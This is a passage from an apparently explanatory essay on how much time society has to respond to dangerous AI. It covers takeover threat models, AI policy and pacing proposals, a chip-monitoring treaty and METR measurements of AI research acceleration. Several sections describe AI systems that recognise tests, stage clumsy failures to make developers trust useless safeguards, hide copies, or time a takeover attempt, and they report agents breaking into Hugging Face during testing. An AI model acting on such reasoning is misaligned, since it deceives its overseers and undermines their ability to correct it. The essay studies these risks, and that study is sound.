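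Yudkowsky gave a more general reason for pessimism in 2017, which he called the law of continued failure. He argued that a society handling a problem badly in many ways at once will not suddenly become competent after another shock. The book's resources leave more room for hope. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in many governments already had such a ban in mind.

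### A deadline that nobody notices

Society could also pass the point of no return without any dramatic event. In one scenario from Kokotajlo, many weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but people use it to divide the public so deeply that no government will take the risk from AI seriously.

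Society has one doubling time less to respond for each halving of the capability level at which action stops helping. Suppose society loses the political ability to prevent a takeover when AI reaches a quarter of the capability a takeover requires. If capability doubles every 4 months, a warning sign at one eighth of the takeover level then leaves 4 months to act, rather than the 12 months society would have if it could still act until AI reached the takeover level.

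Kokotajlo's scenarios show that this could happen but don't show that it is likely. They are also hard to test, because nobody can directly observe the loss of an opportunity. Observers can track some of the conditions that would cause it, such as AI companies' spending on lobbying and the economic cost of a halt. People can also regain influence, since an industry that seems too powerful to regulate may lose its political allies after a scandal.

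### Systems that anticipate their observers

A capable AI might know that it was being tested and foresee what its developers would conclude from its behavior. Some people worry that it could even stage a failure. For instance, it might abandon its takeover attempts whenever developers added a certain instruction, so that the developers came to trust a useless safeguard. Or it might deliberately make a clumsy takeover attempt, so that governments halted rival projects while hidden copies of it carried on.

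The evidence so far supports only the first step of this argument. Clark reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, showed many more signs of situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. To stage a failure, a system would also need lasting goals and an accurate idea of how people would react. Doing so would reveal that the system was untrustworthy. Behaving well in tests would be easier and safer for it than staging a failure.

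That alone would make the tests much less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous, that safe models pass a test 99% of the time and that dangerous ones pass it 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 90% of the time and always pass when they do. They then pass 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Dangerous models also fail a tenth as often, so developers get far fewer warnings. The effect grows as models get better at recognising tests.

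### Why clumsy failures may come first

Much of this case assumes an AI that keeps the same goals and can wait until it is strong enough to win. Critics reply that developers retrain and replace models so often that a model with aims of its own might never get a better chance than its present one. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance later, but there is only a 2% chance that it, or a successor with the same goals, will still exist by then. Waiting gives it a 1.8% chance overall, so it would do better to act now, and people would probably see it fail.

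The abilities of current models are also uneven. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers may be poor at predicting how people will respond, and so attempt something it can't finish. If progress slowed or stalled, such failures would have more time to happen.

A model that expected to pass its goals on to its successors might still wait. In the example, if its goals had a 10% chance of surviving instead of 2%, waiting would give it a 9% chance of success, compared with 5% if it acted now. The first reports of 2026 partly support the critics, since an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was a public failure well short of catastrophe. But these reports cannot prove that a clumsy failure will always come before a decisive one.

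## The view that time must be secured in advance

People who hold the two views above mostly treat the time available as determined by the technology. A third group thinks it depends on preparation. On this view, exponential growth alone guarantees neither enough time nor too little, because people can shorten the response time by deciding in advance how to respond to warning signs, and lengthen the response window by slowing AI down.

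If governments agreed beforehand on what a particular test result means and what response it requires, they could at best skip the 9 months of agreeing and deciding in the illustrative response above, shortening it from 16 months to 7. The table shows the highest capability level, as a share of the dangerous level, at which a warning sign would still leave enough time to respond.

| | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 8 months |
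|---|---|---|
| Response takes 16 months | 6% | 25% |
| Response takes 7 months | 30% | 55% |

With these numbers, deciding in advance helps about as much as halving the speed of AI progress. One country can also decide in advance on its own.

### Why legislation falls behind

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He grants that governments often have good reason to be slow, since their powers are grave, but he worries that the steps they were taking by mid-2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

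Amodei also explains why his company, Anthropic, did not ask for strict rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024, it thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act against its developers' wishes, but it could not say what form these risks would take or how to test for them. It therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, in order to collect evidence for well-aimed rules later. In his view, this period of gathering evidence ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

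He now wants governments to regulate the most advanced models like airplanes. Independent testers would examine each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests or authorise private organisations to do so. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release.

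Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Such a law would remove most of the decision stage, because the legislature would already have decided and an official would only have to apply the law. But a power over releases would not address harm that a model causes before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic's proposal would also require developers to secure the computers on which they build and test models, which is more relevant to such cases.

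### The call to slow down

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that better testing was not enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

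His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

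*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists possible international agreements, from the easiest to the hardest. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also agree to test models before release, set a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself, or limit AI development as a whole.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone seriously, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he expects an extra year or two of work on them to reduce the risk greatly. OpenAI prefers a gradual takeoff for the same reason, but Amodei wants companies to choose the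 slower pace rather than hope that an early start will produce it.

Gaining a year or two would require a large slowdown. If three doublings remain and each takes 4 months, gaining one year means stretching the doubling time to 8 months, and gaining two years means stretching it to 12. Companies would have to cut the speed of progress by half or by two-thirds, and keep it there through all three doublings.

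Within nine hours of the proposal, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, names Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had already asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported.

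The executives agreed that AI development should slow down but did not say by how much. Altman wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be". Almost any policy that delayed progress at all would fit that description. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay appeared, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

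### Preparations that make a warning usable

A warning is easier to use if people have agreed in advance what will count as one. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They study the dangerous ability, put safeguards in place and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. If everyone has defined failure precisely enough beforehand, nobody has to argue after the test about whether the result is alarming.

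Some companies have set thresholds for themselves, and at least one of these has led to action. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this, but its rule allowed it to act without waiting for a firm answer. It still released the model on schedule, with the safeguards the rule called for.

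OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). No agreement required its competitors to pause too. A company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to competitors, so it has a reason to resume quickly.

Conditional promises are meant to solve this problem. In a June statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company made only this promise, all of them could keep it while none slowed down. The promise becomes useful once companies can check what the others are doing and there is a set date or test result at which they all start slowing down.

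AI companies have made some progress on safety checks. On 29 September, six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards.

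OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. The promise was two months old, and OpenAI had faced nothing worse than ordinary business pressure since Altman made it.

There is still no shared limit that a test result could trigger. OpenAI and Anthropic agree on measuring progress but not on when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Measurement mainly shortens the time needed to notice a warning sign, which was 1 month of the 16 in the illustrative example. Advance planning could save 9 months, but only if people agree on what they must do in response to a measurement.

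Some preparations don't require agreement about AI. Anthropic's proposal recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new disease outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in power grids and hospitals. These measures would help regardless of which model caused harm, and most would be useful even if AI caused none. Anthropic concedes that there is much less to recommend against loss of control. It suggests developing ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers. A government that waited until it needed such tools would respond more slowly, because it would first have to invent them.

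It also matters who sets the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set limits for everyone while exempt from competition law. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the companies control the audits until they make their commitments firm and public.

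Leading AI companies do gain from rules that preserve their lead. That is a stronger reason to have a public body choose the limits and the auditors than to go without them. Hassabis had already suggested a middle course in July, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared.

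### A treaty to delay superintelligence

The most detailed plan for gaining more time to respond is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026. They present its central proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time to make its systems safe without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

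The deal works by controlling chips, which are easier to count than ideas. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how the two countries would check on each other. Each would first gain control of almost all the AI chips on its territory, then move them to licensed data centers that the other country's auditors could inspect. Monitoring devices would show both governments what the chips were doing, and the auditors would make sure that nobody had tampered with the devices. Other auditors would watch the chip factories to make sure that new chips also went to licensed sites. By this account, the United States could be confident that the system covered at least 98.5% of China's chips.

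A secret project could use the remaining 1.5% of computing power, which is about six doublings less than the total. With similar algorithms, it would be far behind the open projects, though it might not be if its algorithms were much better.

The monitoring technology does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. If governments began only after an alarming event, three to six doublings would pass during this step alone, at a doubling time of 4 months. Starting now has few downsides by comparison and commits nobody to a treaty.

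Under Plan A, the ten-year delay before superintelligence would still be a time of enormous upheaval. In the scenario, the economy comes to double roughly every year, which is the speed Christiano uses to mark a fast takeoff if no slower doubling comes first. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Governments would therefore have to maintain a treaty while most of their citizens lost their jobs.

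Much of the criticism concerns algorithms. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that someone might find a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, where no inspector would look. The plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress but lets computing power keep growing. One reader noted that a breakthrough would then have a larger effect than usual, because so many chips would be ready to run it. This is the compute overhang that OpenAI's strategy was supposed to avoid. Another reader would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

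One critic wanted to go further and forbid researchers to share new ideas about AI. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the arguments that a system is safe, though he was open to restrictions if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Secrecy also makes the treaty harder to verify. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't. If the research were published, more people could misuse it, but both governments would at least know what to look for.

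### The evidence dilemma

Both kinds of preparation require people to act before they know exactly what they face. The International AI Safety Report (second edition, February 2026), a review of the science by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to a danger that they can no longer prevent.

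A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p and would do harm H, and that a rule against it costs C. An early rule has a probability q of fitting the danger. A rule written after clear evidence always fits, but it has only a probability w of arriving in time. Society pays for the early rule in any case, and for the late one only if the danger proves real. Acting early is then better on average if

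p × H × (q − w) > (1 − p) × C

High stakes justify an early rule only if it is also more likely to work than a late one. If there is a 10% chance of a harm 100 times as large as the cost of the rule, acting early is better when the early rule's chance of fitting the problem exceeds the late rule's chance of arriving in time by more than 9 percentage points. If those chances are 30% and 50%, waiting is better, however large the harm. If faster progress cuts the late rule's chance from 50% to 10%, acting early is better.

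Experience shows that q can be low. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, items that mattered very little were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Amending a law is much harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

The threshold in Anthropic's proposal could go out of date in the same way. Suppose better algorithms every year halve the computation needed for a given ability. After three years, a model trained with an eighth of 10²⁵ operations could do what a model at the threshold does today, and the law would not cover it. The law would also not cover a dangerous model from a company too small to meet the financial conditions.

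Lawmakers can escape part of the dilemma by requiring tests of the most capable models now and giving an official the power to stop a release, while letting an agency revise the tests and the threshold as evidence comes in. This makes an early rule more likely to fit. They can also draft a stricter law without passing it, so that a rule adopted later is more likely to arrive in time. Neither measure helps much if the agency has no staff who understand the technology, or if the companies write its tests.

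### Rivals and lost benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is that others would not. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a US Treasury official said, according to Axios. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between countries was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, seemed uninterested in a slowdown shortly before they were due to meet in September.

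Companies face the same difficulty at home. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July petition acknowledged that no single one could reasonably drop out of the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The usual remedy is an agreement that each side can verify, which is why Amodei's plan begins with evaluators and Plan A with auditors.

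Amodei adds that a moderate speed limit would do little harm to the leader's position, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. This holds arithmetically if both sides slow down in proportion. If American systems are four times as capable as Chinese ones and capability doubles every 4 months, China needs 8 months to reach the present American level. If both countries slow to a doubling every 8 months, American systems remain four times as capable, and China needs 16 months.

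But China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind, and it would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by offering benefits such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would refuse for that reason. Inspectors can reassure each side that the other is not cheating, but they cannot settle how strong each side should end up. This is the most serious difficulty for Plan A. It is a weaker objection to narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and hardly applies to preparations that a country makes at home.

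Delay would also lead to deaths that faster progress could prevent. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Governments could offset some of the harm from delay by approving drugs faster. Testing and approval typically take seven or eight years, and shortening them by a year would get a drug to patients just as early as discovering it a year sooner. Amodei wants regulators to speed up medicine while they slow down AI.

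Suppose that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay still saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who takes that danger seriously will consider this a small reduction. But waiting alone would not achieve it, because the chance falls only if researchers learn something during the year that makes the next systems safer.

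## Is AI progress exponential, or is it speeding up?

Any plan to gain time has to assume some speed of progress. If doubling times are getting shorter, most of the windows calculated above are too long. METR's time-horizon measurements are the best-known evidence on this, but their method has known weaknesses.

### How METR gets its figures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what scores on ordinary benchmarks meant for real work. The version METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

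METR times most tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals lack the background knowledge an employee would have, so someone who did the work every day would probably be faster.

An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

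chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. Success rates on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

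These are some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

As the first section noted, METR's estimate of the doubling time is lower the later the trend starts, whereas a constant doubling time would give roughly the same estimate from any starting year. The estimate from 2019 is 196 days, which is outside the confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. However, METR had put the trend since 2023 at 165 days before it changed its set of tasks, so the choice of tasks affects the estimate almost as much as the choice of starting year. METR also found in March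 2025 that an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better than a hyperbola, in which each doubling is shorter than the last, so any acceleration is recent.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023.

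### How far to trust the trend

The horizons of the best models are much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others take. In March, METR (2026) noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models succeeded at nearly all the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

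*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but allowed for error in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out.

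Such an error would still affect the response window, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months if capability doubles every 4 months. ErnestScribbler also could not test for one possible bias. If METR's most skilled testers took the hardest tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's figure.

Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

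Judging by the dates, this doesn't explain the recent speed, because growth was faster where each doubling was harder. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, mostly through the easy range, took 23 months, or one doubling every 5.7 months. Going from there to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours took nine months, or one doubling every 3.7 months. The intervals in the table are too wide for two such comparisons to prove that progress sped up, but Fithian's result makes it more likely.

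### Work that a program can't check

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

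In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from everyday work at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading. He compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance on the companies' own work. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons double every 4 months and AI becomes dangerous only when it can do messy work of a certain length, Naam's figures would put that point about 20 months further off.

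He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That would matter more, because a longer doubling time lengthens the whole window. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, which is too short to establish a different trend. Some real requests are also impossible as written. If a tenth are, a model must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

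Which trend matters depends on the danger. METR's tasks are a fair guide to progress in cyberattacks, because an attempt to break into a computer clearly succeeds or fails. The internal data are more relevant to running a research program without people, which takes judgment, though AI research also includes work that clearly succeeds or fails.

### What acceleration does to the window

A small change to the equation for exponential growth describes progress that feeds on itself. Let C be capability and t time:

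dC/dt = k × C^(1+e)

If e is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If e is positive, the percentage growth rate rises as capability rises. Integrating from C to 2C gives the time that one doubling takes:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−e)) / (k × e × C^e)

Capability appears in the doubling time only as C^e in the denominator, so each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before.

Suppose a sign appears three doublings before the dangerous level, and the first of them takes 6 months. At a constant rate, the window is 18 months. If each doubling takes 80% of the time of the one before, which means that e is about 0.32, the three take 6, 4.8 and 3.84 months, or 14.6 in all. The loss of three and a half months is modest, but it grows quickly when the sign comes earlier:

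| Doublings left when the sign appears | Constant doubling time | Each takes 80% as long as the last | Each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 14.6 months | 10.5 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 22.1 months | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 26.8 months | just under 12 months |

The last column is the series that Christiano suggested for the period after AI has doubled the speed of AI research.

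An earlier sign always gives more time to respond if doubling times are constant, but if they shrink, the total time is limited to the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − 2^(−e). In the 80% case, the limit is 6/0.2, or 30 months. A response that took longer would fail however many doublings remained, unless something slowed the growth. The 16-month response from the earlier example would still work, but only if the sign came before capability reached 9% of the dangerous level, compared with 16% at a constant rate.

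Under the equation, capability becomes infinite after 30 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. This affects the response window only if it happens before capability reaches the dangerous level. Acceleration also widens the gap between a leader and a follower on the same path, which is relevant to whether a small lead could be decisive.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most plausible cause of such growth is AI that does AI research. Tom Davidson modelled this in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his compute-centric model, AI's abilities depend on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As this product grows, AI can do more of the economy's work, including research on chips and algorithms, which makes the product grow faster. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being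 able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to being able to do all of them.

A 16-month response would fit within three years if the warning sign came near the start. But Davidson's model included growth in the number and quality of chips, which requires factories and takes years. In later work, he examines whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he divides the feedback loop into stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. The condition for the loop to sustain itself follows from putting a number on each stage. Suppose that each doubling of capability brings x doublings of research labour, and that each doubling of labour brings y doublings of total effort. Suppose also that when effort grows steadily, capability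 doubles z times for each doubling of effort. A low z means that ideas are getting harder to find. Capability's growth rate is then proportional to C^(xy − 1/z), so that

e = x × y − 1/z

Progress accelerates by itself if e is positive, that is, if x × y × z is greater than 1. If x and y are both 1 and z is 1.5, e is one third and each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, almost exactly as in the example above. Now suppose that AI is just as good at research, but researchers lack the computing power to run all the experiments they can think of, which lowers y to 0.6. Then e is slightly negative, and each doubling takes about 5% longer than the one before.

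Nobody has measured x, y and z precisely. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

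METR's estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The news site Bot Mutiny describes it in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, or that other companies fit their models more closely to the benchmarks.

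*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

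In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (reported in Engadget by Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

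The 26% alone can't explain the speed-up that METR found. Even if Claude had done that share instantly, and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead, or doing work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Experiments are a more reliable way to measure how much AI helps researchers than surveys are. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Participants with the newer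 model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success, so the gain on research as a whole could be much smaller.

### A faster rate or a rising one

METR found that progress is twice as fast, but this doesn't show that it will keep accelerating. Progress may have settled at a new, faster rate. The response window would then be half as long as before, but the formula for it would still hold. Progress might also have jumped once and returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but says the models Anthropic has used internally rule this out.

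A growth rate can also rise for a while without any feedback loop, because the fastest-growing companies make up more of the total each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold a year, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company is accelerating. The rate stops rising once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total.

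Something similar may have happened to AI's abilities, with reinforcement learning as the newer and faster source of progress. Davidson thinks reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time without any increase in research effort. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. If so, the acceleration would fade once developers had used up the easy gains, unless AI's own contribution kept growing.

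### Chips, experiments and data

Growth in the supply of computing power has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its doubling time has lengthened from under 5 months to about 9, while the doubling time of METR's horizons has shortened.

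Developers have evidently been getting more progress out of each increase in hardware, which fits METR's view that computing power doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. If chip growth stays slower, chips will contribute less and further acceleration will depend more on software.

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for training the final model. If a project spends half its time designing and programming experiments and the other half waiting for them to run, infinitely fast AI researchers could at most double its speed. To do better, they would have to choose more informative experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones. But some algorithms work only in very large models, so nobody can find them by experimenting on small models.

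Davidson points out that progress has already roughly doubled in speed mainly through added labour. This rules out the strictest view, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows at the same rate. Computing power could still run short later, which he always considered more plausible. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within the next year.

Data may be the tighter limit for research that depends on judgment. A model can practise programming millions of times, with a computer marking every attempt, but it may take a year to learn whether a research agenda is good. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

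Davidson concludes that the evidence on whether the loop will sustain itself "could go either way". Even if the loop does not sustain itself, he expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. That would shorten a 4-month doubling time to between 1.3 and 2 months, so a warning sign three doublings before the dangerous level would leave 4 to 6 months to respond. Exponential growth can therefore be too fast for a 16-month response, even if progress does not accelerate indefinitely.

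### What forecasters expect

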